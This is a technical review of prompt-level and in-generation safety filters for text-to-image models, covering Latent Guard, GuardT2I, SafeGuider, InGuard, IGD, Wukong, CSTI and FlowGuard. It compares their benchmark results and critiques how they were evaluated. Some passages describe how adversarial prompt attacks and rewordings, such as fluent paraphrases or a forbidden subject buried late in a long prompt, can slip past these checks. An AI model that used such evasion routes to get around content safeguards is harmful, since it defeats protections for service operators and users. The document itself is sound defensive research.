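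The supplement adds tests on three published attack methods, all of which, according to Liu and colleagues, use CLIP's latent space to optimise the prompt. Latent Guard had an AUC of 0.955 on Ring-A-Bell, 0.887 on SneakyPrompt and 0.881 on P4D. Its accuracy, in the same order, was 0.870, 0.806 and 0.801, this time higher than the language model's on all three. The attacks search for prompts in different ways, but none of them optimises prompts to evade Latent Guard.

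The controls also have a gap. Only the unsafe prompts contain strings of odd tokens, while the safe ones are all fluent captions, so a check could score well by reacting to the odd tokens. Latent Guard saw no such strings in training, so it could not have learned to detect them, but unfamiliar input can land near a concept by accident. The plain CLIP similarity score gives some reason to suspect this. Its AUC on P4D was 0.145, which means it placed the harmless caption closer to the forbidden concepts than the attack prompt in about 86% of pairs. Latent Guard must be using something in the token vectors that this score misses, which might be the hidden concept or the strangeness of the text. One could test which by inserting strings optimised to mean "kissed" or "flowers" into the safe captions.

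The examples do not help to settle this, because they include none of Latent Guard's misses or false alarms. The paper and its supplement print 24 prompts with each method's verdict, and Latent Guard blocks all 24. Its accuracy on these tests was between 0.82 and 0.87, so it got roughly one prompt in six wrong.

Latent Guard's code and trained parameters have been publicly available since 25 September 2024, according to its project page. The paper's supplement warns that attackers can use them to design prompts that evade it, and advises services to generate their own pairs of prompts for training.

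### Prompts from other collections

Two further tests used prompts that Mixtral did not write. Unsafe Diffusion contains both safe and unsafe prompts, but I2P contains only unsafe ones, so Liu and colleagues added ordinary picture captions from the COCO dataset and named the result I2P++. With the 578 training concepts on the list, Latent Guard had an accuracy of 0.794 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.701 on I2P++, compared with 0.752 and 0.650 for the language model.

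The researchers tuned the threshold on each dataset, for every method that has one, so the accuracies are optimistic. The AUC, which needs no threshold, was 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.749 on I2P++. On I2P++, Latent Guard therefore ranked a harmless caption as more dangerous than an unsafe prompt in about a quarter of pairs, even though the two groups come from different sources and differ in style. Li and colleagues later reported a worse result, an average detection rate of 40.27% at a 5% false-alarm rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

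In another test, Liu and colleagues generated an image for every prompt, replaced the images of blocked prompts with blank ones, and counted how many the image classifiers still flagged. On Unsafe Diffusion, the share of flagged images fell from 47.1% without any safeguard to 2.9% with Latent Guard. This result is much weaker than it looks because the measure ignores false alarms, so a check that blocked every prompt would bring the share to zero. About a fifth of Latent Guard's decisions on this dataset were wrong, either blocking safe prompts or allowing unsafe ones.

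The researchers trained the same kind of network as a plain classifier, with no concept list, to test whether the list helps. It scored 0.737 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.654 on I2P++, about five points below Latent Guard. Some of this difference may come from the threshold, if the classifier kept the default.

### How much depends on the list

The researchers also removed concepts from the list at random, without retraining. The table gives the accuracy for each share of the list that remained.

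| Share of list kept | CoPro explicit, training concepts | CoPro explicit, held-out concepts | Unsafe Diffusion | I2P++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.868 | 0.867 | 0.794 | 0.701 |
| 50% | 0.861 | 0.809 | 0.600 | 0.629 |
| 25% | 0.849 | 0.740 | 0.560 | 0.596 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.620 | 0.548 | 0.561 |

Liu and colleagues present the decline as proof that Latent Guard uses the list, and so that an operator can change what it blocks. But the operator also has to foresee much of what should be blocked, because with only a tenth of the list, accuracy on both outside collections is close to guessing.

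Shortening the list reduces accuracy less on CoPro. Accuracy was 0.810 with about 58 of the training concepts and 0.809 with about 72 of the held-out ones. Many CoPro concepts are similar, so when one is removed, another often catches its prompts. The outside collections did not show the same robustness. With 289 concepts on the list, Latent Guard scored 0.861 on CoPro and 0.600 on Unsafe Diffusion. Prompts from outside CoPro may express their subject less directly than captions built around a single word. The threshold could also contribute, because removing concepts can raise a prompt's distance to the nearest listed concept but never lower it, so a threshold tuned for the full list would let too many prompts through.

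The supplement acknowledges that no list can include every concept and leaves operators to write their own. It also recommends against relying on Latent Guard alone. It advises services to check the prompt against an ordinary word list first, then use Latent Guard to catch reworded requests, generate the image with a method that steers away from unsafe content, and run a classifier on the finished image.

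## Other checks that read the prompt embedding

Latent Guard depends on its operator to foresee what to forbid. When Liu and colleagues cut its list of forbidden concepts to a tenth of its size, its accuracy on prompts from outside collections fell almost to chance. Three other checks read the prompt embedding without comparing it with such a list. GuardT2I translates the embedding back into words, SafeGuider classifies a single vector from it, and the prompt classifier in Alibaba's InGuard classifies the average of the embedding's vectors. The prompts they catch depend mostly on how their developers trained them.

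### GuardT2I: translating the embedding into text

Many adversarial prompts read as nonsense, yet the generator draws what the attacker wants. In *GuardT2I* (NeurIPS 2024), Yang, Gao and colleagues reasoned that the embedding of such a prompt must still contain the forbidden request, and that a language model could write that request out in plain words. They tested the check on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

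The translator is a pretrained language model with 24 layers. Yang and colleagues added cross-attention to each layer, so that the model can draw on the prompt embedding while it writes. They fine-tuned it on 10 million captions from LAION-COCO, a collection of captions for pictures on the web. For each caption, with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, they computed the embedding $e$ and trained the model to reproduce the caption by minimising

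$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};\,e)$$

During training, the model predicts each token from the embedding and the true tokens before it. This makes learning easier, but the model can predict many words from ordinary language patterns alone. After "a white teddy bear wearing a birthday", it can predict "hat" almost without using the embedding. In use, the model's own output replaces the true tokens, so an early mistake can cause later ones.

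The training data needs no safety labels and contains no attacks. Yang and colleagues left the captions unfiltered because a model that had never seen sexual captions could not describe sexual content.

GuardT2I then applies two tests to the translation:

1. It looks for any of 25 forbidden words. The operator can change this list at any time.
2. A sentence-similarity model compares the translation with the prompt that the user typed. GuardT2I flags the prompt if the two are too different.

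For the prompt "A rose pattern with many different flowers", the translation added "and roses", and the similarity was 0.98. For one adversarial prompt, made up partly of word fragments, the translation plainly described a couple having sex, and the similarity was 0.10.

The similarity test measures how faithfully the model reproduced the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. If a service forbids pictures of dogs, "A spaniel asleep by the fire" should come back almost word for word, so it would pass unless "spaniel" is on the word list. Against fluent rewordings, GuardT2I is therefore little better than a word list. One of the failures that Yang and colleagues print fits this pattern. A request for a news photo of Donald Trump in jail got through, although the translation was correct. They suggest adding his name to the list.

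Their own experiments show how much the check relies on similarity. On three of four attack collections, the word list alone had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.53. Because a word list gives only a yes or no, this means its detection rate was 4 to 7 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Its AUC was 0.80 on the fourth, MMA-Diffusion, a collection of computer-made attacks that some of the same researchers had developed. The similarity test alone had an AUC of at least 0.91 on all four.

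The full check did better on most collections than the commercial text classifiers it was compared with. OpenAI's moderation service came closest on average.

| Attack collection | GuardT2I, AUC | OpenAI moderation, AUC | GuardT2I, false-alarm rate at 95% detection | OpenAI moderation, false-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 0.979 | 0.985 | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.989 | 0.730 | 6.6% | 40.2% |
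| I2P, sexual prompts | 0.931 | 0.919 | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| I2P, all themes | 0.926 | 0.846 | 35.0% | 59.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| P4D | 0.984 | 0.957 | 41.7% | 25.4% |

GuardT2I's average AUC in these tests is 0.968. The paper's text gives the average as 98.36%, but that is the P4D result. The translator was not trained on any attacks, so all six collections were new to it. Its AUC was lowest on I2P, the only collection that people wrote. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, 26.4% of the sexual I2P prompts succeeded, compared with 3% to 10% of the computer-made attacks.

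Even the I2P result may partly reflect the style of the prompts. Many I2P prompts are strings of tags and artists' names, and a model trained on captions would probably reproduce harmless prompts in that style badly too. The main text of the paper doesn't name the source of its harmless prompts, so it is hard to tell how much the scores depend on style. There is reason for concern, because Qi and colleagues later found that GuardT2I refused 73% of the harmless prompts in one collection of web captions and 48% in another collection of captions.

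Speed is less of a problem. The translation and comparison together took 0.059 seconds, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 17.8 seconds to generate an image on the same hardware. The check can run during generation and stop it early.

### SafeGuider: classifying the end marker

SafeGuider reads only the 768-number vector at the marker that ends the prompt. Its classifier, a small three-layer network, turns that vector into a safety score between 0 and 1 and treats a prompt scoring 0.5 or less as unsafe. Qi and colleagues want it to catch seven kinds of content: pornography, violence, hate, harassment, self-harm, shocking images and illegal activity.

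They trained the classifier on about 80% of their web captions and attack prompts. The attack prompts include 8,585 from META, a red-teaming project's collection, and 2,000 from MMA-Diffusion. META prompts mostly read as normal language and often avoid explicit terms, whereas MMA-Diffusion prompts are full of odd fragments. The loss averages the errors on harmless and attack prompts separately, so the larger group doesn't dominate.

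Before building the classifier, Qi and colleagues measured the distances between the three groups' end-marker vectors using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two collections of vectors follow the same distribution. The discrepancy was 0.496 between the harmless captions and the META prompts, 0.993 between the captions and the MMA-Diffusion prompts, and 1.000 between the two hostile groups.

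Qi and colleagues take these gaps as a sign that the end marker can separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. But the META prompts lie much closer to the harmless captions than to the other attacks. If the gaps mainly reflected harm, the two hostile groups should lie closer to each other than to the captions. The form of the text seems to matter at least as much as its content. A classifier can still find a direction that separates both hostile groups from the captions, but the distances don't show that this direction represents harm.

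Qi and colleagues tested the classifier on the remaining 20% of the training collections and on four collections not used in training. They also ran GuardT2I on the same prompts. The table gives the share of hostile prompts that each check missed.

| Test prompts | Relation to SafeGuider's training data | SafeGuider, missed | GuardT2I, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| META, sexual | Same collection | 2.05% | 26.33% |
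| META, other themes | Same collection | 1.34% | 31.24% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Same collection | 1.12% | 17.70% |
| I2P, sexual | New collection | 5.48% | 25.46% |
| I2P, other themes | New collection | 1.40% | 33.68% |
| SneakyPrompt | New collection | 2.78% | 6.50% |
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | New collection | 0.01% | 0.82% |
| Ring-A-Bell, other themes | New collection | 0.01% | 2.27% |
| P4D | New collection | 0.46% | 11.01% |

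The Ring-A-Bell figure of 0.01% is presumably zero. Several other checks' miss rates on its sexual prompts are multiples of about 0.41%, which suggests the set has about 243 prompts. A check that misses none of 243 prompts could still have a true miss rate of about 1%.

These miss rates are very low, and the false-alarm rate was below 1% on ordinary captions. The new collections test unfamiliar prompts, since SafeGuider trained on none of them, but they repeat a weakness of the training data. The harmless prompts are again captions of photographs, while the hostile ones are again either strings of fragments or prompts that people wrote for image generators. A classifier that flagged every prompt that doesn't read like a caption would therefore do well. Ruling this out would require testing harmless prompts that contain tags and artists' names.

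Qi and colleagues also count every prompt in a hostile collection as unsafe. For I2P, this favours a check that reacts to style, because image classifiers in Liu and colleagues' tests passed most of the pictures generated from its prompts.

When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it doesn't refuse the request. It searches for a safer version by leaving out tokens:

1. It removes each token in turn, encodes what remains and records the new safety score. This ranks the tokens by how much they contribute to the danger.
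2. It then tries combinations of removals, keeping the six most promising versions at each step, for up to 25 steps.
3. It looks for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose end-marker vector still has a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original one. The generator makes the picture from that version.

If the service forbids dogs, the prompt "a dog asleep under a table in a crowded library" might lose "dog" and "asleep" and produce a picture of a library. The search added about 12 seconds per prompt on average, on top of the 65 seconds it took to generate the picture.

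The rewritten prompts are not always safe. SafeGuider reduced the amount of nudity that an image detector found by 81.71% on the sexual Ring-A-Bell prompts and by 82.57% on P4D. The classifier had flagged almost all of these prompts, so the remaining nudity must come mainly from rewritten ones. Either the search often ended without reaching its safety target, or the classifier gave high scores to prompts that still produced nudity. The second explanation would be more worrying, because it would mean that the end-marker vector can score as safe when the rest of the embedding is unsafe. Qi and colleagues do not report the final scores, which would show which explanation is right.

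### InGuard: averaging the vectors and grading severity

The prompt classifier in *InGuard* uses every token vector, but only through their average:

$$\bar e=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L}m_i\,e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}m_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $L$ is the number of positions. The mask $m_i$ is 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding. A small network with three outputs then grades sexual content and gore, each from 0 to 5, and identifies copyrighted characters.

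To create the training prompts, a model that reads images described real pictures from the internet in English and Chinese, writing each description as a prompt that would reproduce the picture. Since pictures of copyrighted characters were scarce, a language model also wrote characters into harmless prompts. Another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, assigned the grades. The classifier therefore learns from detailed scenes, including harmless ones close to the boundary, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", which resembles the character Doraemon but is allowed.

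The grades let the service block some prompts and correct others. On all five generators, the classifier blocks prompts at sexual level 5, which includes full nudity and sexual acts. Prompts at level 3, which includes lingerie, or level 4 go to a component that corrects the embedding. The presence of any of five controlled characters (Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob) also leads to correction, but never to a block at this stage. A detector then checks the image latent of everything the service generates.

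The gore scale is less consistently ordered by severity. Level 2 covers stabbing, torture and war without blood, while level 3 covers "mild tension", such as a dark atmosphere. A threshold of 3 would therefore block a gloomy street but not a stabbing. The thresholds in use instead treat the two alike. The service blocks both on Qwen-Image-2512 and InternVL-U, where the threshold is 2, and sends both to correction on HunyuanImage-2.1 and FLUX.2-klein, where it is 4.

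For comparison, Alibaba's researchers tested two external text classifiers that use the small language encoders mE5 and mBERT. The accuracies below are the share of 10,000 test prompts that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Source of the vectors | Sexual content | Gore | Characters | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External, mE5 | mE5-base | 90.67% | 93.65% | 97.19% | 8.01% |
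| External, mBERT | mBERT-cased | 89.15% | 92.63% | 96.12% | 13.08% |
| InGuard on Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3-4B | 93.01% | 95.20% | 98.15% | 6.56% |
| InGuard on Qwen-Image-2512 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.19% | 95.51% | 98.23% | 4.97% |
| InGuard on HunyuanImage-2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ByT5 | 93.61% | 95.58% | 98.38% | 4.94% |
| InGuard on FLUX.2-klein | Qwen3-8B | 93.76% | 95.83% | 98.76% | 4.94% |
| InGuard on InternVL-U | InternVL3.5 | 93.21% | 95.52% | 98.23% | 3.80% |

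InGuard's classifier did better on every measure and every generator. On sexual content it made 25% to 33% fewer errors than mE5. It also adds only 6 to 16 million parameters, compared with 282 million for mE5, because it reuses the text encoder that the generator already runs.

The generators' encoders may do better in this comparison because of their size, not because their representations contain something special. They are language models with billions of parameters, and larger language models usually produce better vectors. A fairer test would put the same small classifier on a separate language model of equal size. Using the generator's encoder still has a practical advantage, because the operator gets a large model's vectors without running another model.

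The accuracies are less informative than the threshold results. At least 76% of the test prompts are not pornographic, so a classifier that always answered "level 0" could score as high as 76%. Accuracy also counts an error between levels 1 and 2 as much as one between 0 and 5. In the threshold results, InGuard's classifier flagged 95% to 99% of the requests that produced an unsafe picture, depending on the generator, and mE5 flagged 93% to 98%. Gore was harder to detect, and InGuard's classifier flagged only 89% of the requests that led to it on HunyuanImage-2.1 and InternVL-U. Some of those prompts may not have mentioned blood that the generator added.

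*InGuard* reports no test of this classifier alone on prompts from outside collections. The researchers kept all prompts from one source picture on the same side of the split, which keeps near-copies out of the test. But they used the same procedure to write and grade the prompts on both sides, and the same five characters appear in each. The results show that the classifier handles new scenes in a familiar style, but they provide little evidence of how it handles prompts that people type themselves. The researchers list adversarial rewriting among the problems they have yet to address.

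### What each reading discards

All three checks base their decisions on something simpler than the full embedding that the generator receives, and each can lose a different part of a request. The examples again assume a service that forbids pictures of dogs.

| Check | What the decision rests on | What it discards | A rewording that could hide a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardT2I | A translation, its listed words and its similarity to the prompt | Details that the translator leaves out, and the meaning of unlisted words | "A spaniel asleep by the fire" |
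| SafeGuider | The vector at the end marker | The vectors at all other positions | A busy library scene with a spaniel under one of the tables |
| InGuard's classifier | The average token vector | How much each token contributed | A very long description that mentions a spaniel once, at the end |

Averaging weakens a single mention as the prompt gets longer. Suppose that a classifier looks for dogs along a direction $w$, and that only the vector for "spaniel" has a component in that direction. The average then gives

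$$w\cdot\bar e=\frac{1}{L}\,w\cdot e_{\text{spaniel}}$$

so the signal in a prompt of 200 tokens is a twentieth of the signal in a prompt of 10. The denoiser doesn't have this problem, because attention can give most of the weight at one position in the picture to the single token "spaniel".

Real encoders reduce this effect by mixing information between tokens. In a language model such as Qwen3, every token after "spaniel" can contain some information about it. This helps least when the word comes last, since no tokens follow it. The detailed training prompts may also have trained InGuard's classifier to detect faint signals.

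SafeGuider reads the end marker, which comes after every word, so a late mention is no harder for it to read than an early one. However, that single vector still has to summarise the whole scene. SafeGuider's search removes tokens and measures how the score changes, which gives some evidence that single words affect the vector. But the search runs only on prompts that the classifier has already flagged, so it can't show what happens when the vector doesn't clearly represent a forbidden detail.

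GuardT2I has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It reads the full embedding and would probably catch a string of fragments that hides a dog, because the translation would match the prompt poorly. A fluent request that avoids the listed words is much harder for it to catch. In a long prompt, the translator might also leave out the spaniel but keep the library, making the translation similar enough for the prompt to pass.

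These weaknesses follow from the designs, but none of the three papers measures how serious they are in practice. A direct test would add harmless detail, a sentence at a time, to prompts that each check catches, and record when the check stops flagging them and whether the generator still draws the forbidden thing. Latent Guard should miss fewer of these longer prompts, because its cross-attention can pick out the vector for "spaniel" from a long prompt, provided the operator has put dogs on the list.

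## Checks that read the image while it forms

Latent Guard, GuardT2I, SafeGuider and InGuard's prompt classifier all check the prompt before generation starts, so they give the same result whatever image the prompt produces. An in-generation check runs during denoising. It examines intermediate values that depend on the seed as well as the prompt, and stops the generator if it classifies them as unsafe.

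Researchers published five such checks between August 2025 and October 2026. IGD, Wukong and CSTI read what the denoiser computes, while FlowGuard and the detector in InGuard read the image latent.

### What the forming picture adds

In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) counted how often the same prompt leads to both safe and unsafe pictures. They generated ten pictures per prompt from different seeds, using prompts from CoPro, I2P and their own collection, Wukong-Demons. GPT-4o-mini labelled the pictures with help from OpenAI's moderation model.

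| Collection | Unsafe pictures | Prompts with at least one unsafe picture in ten |
|---|---|---|
| CoPro | 21.35% | 56.14% |
| I2P | 32.28% | 82.77% |
| Wukong-Demons | 54.29% | 90.26% |

On I2P, prompts that gave any unsafe pictures gave about four unsafe pictures out of ten on average, so the prompt alone does not determine whether a picture is unsafe. If it did, every prompt would give ten unsafe pictures or none, and the two percentages in each row would be equal.

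The seed matters, but probably for fewer prompts than the table suggests, because labelling errors exaggerate its effect. If the labeller wrongly flagged 5% of safe pictures, about 40% of harmless prompts would seem to have produced at least one unsafe picture in ten tries. The paper's own example is borderline. A sensual prompt produced a picture of hands with each of two seeds, and the labeller passed one and marked the other as sexual.

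Waiting is only useful if the unsafe content appears well before the image is finished. To see how early it appears, Liu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step, then replaced it with one about a dog on the grass for the remaining steps. The finished picture still contained blood. This single example shows that the first step can determine part of the content, but not how often it does.

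### Reading what the denoiser computes

The simplest of the five checks is In-Generation Detection (IGD), which Yang, Shi and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (*Seeing It Before It Happens*, 2025). At step 5 of 50, IGD feeds the denoiser's full noise estimate to a small five-layer network, which classifies the image as safe or unsafe. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, the estimate contains 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers.

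It may seem odd to look for a picture in an estimate of noise. But the formula for a noisy latent can be rearranged to give

$$\epsilon=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

so the noise estimate contains a negative copy of the clean latent $z_0$ that the denoiser expects, multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)}$. Early in generation this factor is small. When $\alpha_t$ is 0.02, for example, it is 0.14. Most of the estimate is then random noise that has nothing to do with safety, and the classifier has to find a faint pattern in it.

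Yang and colleagues argue that this pattern depends on what the generator is about to draw, not on how the user words the request. They compared sexual prompts from I2P with adversarial versions made by the Ring-A-Bell attack, using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The two groups lay apart on the map of prompt embeddings but overlapped on the map of predicted noise. Prompts about bicycles, boats and nudity formed separate clusters on other maps, which makes it less likely that the groups overlapped because the noise estimates contain little information about any prompt. Still, a t-SNE map doesn't measure how well a classifier can separate the groups.

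IGD waits for the image to start forming so that it can check the picture, but its training labels are based on the prompts alone. The researchers trained it on 1,400 I2P prompts, all labelled unsafe, and 1,400 COCO captions. In the Wukong experiments, only about a third of the pictures from I2P prompts were unsafe. IGD's classifier therefore learns to recognise a kind of request, even though its input could reveal more about the picture. It can also use the difference in style between I2P prompts and photo captions, as some prompt checks can.

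A larger classifier did not help. The AUC fell from 0.955 with five layers to 0.928 with ten, and rose slightly to 0.965 with three. But the three-layer version had an accuracy of only 50.15%, so it must have ranked the prompts well but put nearly all of them on the same side of the threshold. An operator could fix this by moving the threshold.

Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), the detector that Li and colleagues fitted on 400 examples, uses a simpler classifier on cleaner input. CSTI takes the activations of one intermediate layer from the two runs of classifier-free guidance, with the prompt and without it, and subtracts them:

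$$D_t=H_t^{p}-H_t^{\varnothing}$$

Here $H_t^{p}$ holds the activations with the prompt $p$, and $H_t^{\varnothing}$ holds those with the empty prompt. Both runs use the same noise, so much of its effect cancels.

The contrast $D_t$ has a value for every channel (one of the features that the layer computes) at every grid position. CSTI reduces each channel to two numbers. If a channel has the values $d_1,\dots,d_N$ at the $N$ positions, these are its mean $m$ and its root mean square $r$ (RMS):

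$$m=\frac{d_1+\dots+d_N}{N},\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{d_1^2+\dots+d_N^2}{N}}$$

The mean keeps the direction of a channel's response to the prompt, and the root mean square (RMS) keeps its strength. If a channel has the values 3, −3, 0 and 0 at four positions, its mean is 0, as if the prompt had no effect, but its RMS is 2.1. If all four values are 1, the mean and RMS are both 1. In the experiments, the average detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate was 85.9% with the mean alone, 82.6% with the RMS alone and 94.5% with both.

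CSTI computes these summaries at steps 5, 10 and 15. The middle of Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser has 1,280 channels, so two summaries per channel at three steps give 7,680 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which examples differ most, reduces these to the 128 numbers in CSTI's weighted sum. Logistic regression sets the weights.

Li and colleagues set the threshold by scoring another 200 harmless prompts. CSTI stops a request if at most 14 of these prompts score as high as the request. If real users' harmless requests resemble the 200, the expected false-alarm rate is at most about 7.5%.

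The subtraction should make CSTI least sensitive to unsafe content that comes from the seed or the generator's tendencies rather than from the prompt. With the earlier prompt "a family picnic in the park", one seed puts a dog on the blanket and another doesn't. Once the dog has begun to form, it is in the noisy latent that both runs receive, so part of its effect on the activations should cancel along with the noise. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and it matters less for their purpose, because they want to stop risky requests even when the picture would have turned out harmless. CSTI also depends on classifier-free guidance. On a generator that runs without it, an operator would have to run the denoiser an extra time at each of the three steps.

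CSTI's averages also discard where in the picture a response occurs. Wukong keeps this information by reusing the cross-attention weights inside the generator. In ordinary cross-attention, each position in the picture assigns weights to the words of the prompt. Wukong swaps the roles, so that each forbidden category assigns weights to positions in the picture:

1. The generator runs nine full steps and most of the tenth, up to the last cross-attention layer in the denoiser. The activations at that point, $\varphi$, have one row per grid position.
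2. The text encoder turns seven category words, such as "violence", "sexual" and "wound" (for self-harm), into vectors. The generator's own weights for prompt words turn these into seven rows, $Q$.
3. The generator's own weights for picture positions turn $\varphi$ into $K$, and a new matrix turns $\varphi$ into $V$. The usual attention formula, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d})\,V$, then gives one feature vector for each category.
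4. A small trained network turns each feature vector into a probability. Wukong stops the generator if the highest of the seven exceeds 0.5.

This works because the generator has already learned in training to match words to image regions. When Liu and colleagues generated a picture of a naked woman, the weights for the word "sexual" were highest over her body, even though the prompt did not contain that word. Replacing these weights with a plain average over all positions lowered the AUC from 0.955 to 0.865 on the Wukong-Demons test set. Averaging dilutes the signal from a small patch of blood in a large room, much as averaging token vectors dilutes the signal from a single word in a long prompt.

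Unlike IGD, Wukong learns from labels on the pictures. Each training example consists of a prompt, a seed and a label for the picture they produced, so the classifier could in principle learn to distinguish two pictures from the same prompt, though it is unclear how far it does. Earlier cross-attention layers have already mixed the prompt into $\varphi$, and the safe examples in the test include COCO captions, which differ from the deliberately unsafe prompts in both subject and style. A network could therefore score well merely by recovering the prompt from the activations.

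The comparison with text-only checks doesn't settle this. None of them had an AUC above 0.78 on the same picture labels, but Liu and colleagues had trained Wukong on that collection and ran most of the text-only checks as released. A better test would compare only pictures that share a prompt. The paper doesn't include this test, although Wukong-Demons has the data for it, with ten seeds for every prompt.

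### Reading the image latent

The image latent contains the picture so far and the remaining noise, but no separate copy of the prompt, so a classifier on the latent has to judge the picture. The noise makes this difficult. FlowGuard reduces the noise by blurring, and InGuard reduces it by calculation.

FlowGuard first turns the latent into a rough picture. The generator's own decoder, $D$, could do this, but it is a large network designed to produce fine detail. Yang and colleagues replaced it with a linear map,

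$$\hat x_t=Wz_t+b$$

in which each value in the picture is a weighted sum of latent values plus a constant. They chose $W$ and $b$ to minimise the average squared difference between $Wz_t+b$ and $D(z_t)$. As few as 100 pairs of latents and pictures were enough to produce recognisable scenes at 128 by 128 pixels. Depending on the generator, the map has between 12 and about 310,000 parameters. Twelve is exactly the number needed to mix four latent channels into three colours with the same recipe at every position.

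The paper explains this success with a Taylor expansion, in which a smooth decoder is almost linear close to any given latent. But the bound on the error grows with the square of the distance from that latent, and real latents are spread widely, so the recognisable pictures are better evidence than this argument that a linear map works.

FlowGuard then removes fine detail. It uses a Fourier transform to split the picture into patterns of different widths and keeps only the broad ones. This removes much of the random noise, which is spread over all widths, but preserves most of the people and furniture, which consist largely of broad patterns. The effect resembles averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging 16 pixels reduces independent noise to a quarter of its strength and leaves a large patch of skin or blood almost unchanged, but it would also blur a small wound into its surroundings.

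Finally, a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, scores the filtered picture. A model labelled the training pictures based on their finished versions, and people labelled the test pictures. Training began with nearly finished pictures, from steps 30 to 49, and moved in four stages to noisier ones, from steps 20 to 30. With this staged training, the F1 score rose from 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 at the last. Without the stages, it peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 at step 49, where the picture is clearest. The classifier trained without stages had apparently learned to recognise unsafe pictures at only one level of noise.

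The same trained classifier is used for every generator, and only the linear map is fitted to each one. Yang and colleagues also tested the classifier on generators that were not used to train it.

*InGuard* deals with the noise by estimating the clean latent directly. Its five generators use flow matching, which treats a noisy latent as a point on the straight line between noise $x_0$ and the clean latent $x_1$:

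$$x_t=t\,x_1+(1-t)\,x_0,\qquad v=x_1-x_0$$

Substituting $x_0=x_1-v$ into the first equation gives the one-step clean estimate:

$$\hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)\,v$$

For example, suppose one number in the latent starts as noise at 2 and will end at −1, so its true velocity is −3. At $t=0.4$ the number has reached 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8 + 0.6 × (−3) = −1, which is correct.

However, the denoiser can only predict the true velocity. Early in generation, many pictures are consistent with the same noisy latent, and a trained network tends to predict the average velocity over them. If this number could equally well end at −1 or 1, the average velocity is about −1.33 and the estimate of its final value is 0, which is neither. The early estimate is therefore a blend of possible pictures, and it sharpens as denoising rules some of them out.

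InGuard's detector is ConvNeXt-Base, an image classifier with 89 million parameters whose first layer the researchers replaced so that it accepts latents. It has separate outputs for pornography, gore and the five controlled characters. Training it directly on generated latents is slow, because each example requires a run of the generator. On Z-Image-Turbo, one such example took about 5 seconds to prepare, while encoding an existing photograph as a latent took 0.1 seconds. The researchers therefore trained the detector in two phases:

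1. A copy of the network that reads ordinary photographs serves as a teacher. The detector receives the same photographs as latents and learns to produce the teacher's features. No safety labels are necessary.
2. The detector then learns to recognise forbidden content from one-step estimates taken during real generations, including borderline ones such as suggestive but not explicit pictures.

The first phase helped most when labelled examples were scarce. On Z-Image-Turbo, it raised the average F1 score by 3.55 points with a pool of 5,000 examples and by 0.82 points with 50,000.

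### Accuracy by denoising step

All five papers report how accuracy depends on the step at which the check reads the image, but they use different measures and test sets, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row.

| Check | Measure | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | AUC | 0.955 at step 5 of 50 | 0.883 at step 15, 0.962 at step 50 |
| Wukong | AUC | Above 0.7 at step 1 of 50 | 0.877 to 0.955 at step 10, depending on the collection |
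| FlowGuard | F1 score | About 0.75 at the earliest steps tested | 0.86 to 0.90 at step 20 of 50 on the generators used in training, about 0.95 at the end |
| InGuard's detector | Average F1 score | Already informative at the first step | 0.26 to 1.71 points below a classifier on finished images, after 44% to 50% of the steps |
| CSTI | Detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate | 86.8% from step 5 alone | 92.2% from step 15 alone, 94.5% from steps 5, 10 and 15 together |

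Wukong and CSTI are useful within the first 5 to 10 steps, while FlowGuard reports its main results at step 20. This is probably because Wukong and CSTI use the denoiser's activations, which contain information about the prompt from the first step, whereas FlowGuard uses the latent, which contains only as much of the picture as has formed. Some of the early accuracy of Wukong and CSTI may therefore come from classifying the prompt rather than the image. Wukong's AUC of 0.7 at the first step, when the input is pure noise, fits this explanation.

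InGuard provides the most direct evidence on what a check loses by judging an image before it is finished. The researchers compared their check with a network of the same type that they trained on an equally large set of finished images.

| Generator | Steps in total | Steps run when the check decides | Steps avoided on a blocked request | F1 score below the finished-image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
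| Z-Image-Turbo | 9 | 4 | 55.6% | 0.26 points |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.83 points |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.90 points |
| FLUX.2-klein | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.38 points |
| InternVL-U | 20 | 9 | 55% | 1.71 points |

So halfway through generation, the one-step estimate contains almost everything this kind of classifier can use. The scores are averages over pornography, gore and characters, so the gap may be larger for one of them. Recognising a wound could plausibly depend more on late detail than recognising the outline of a well-known cartoon character.

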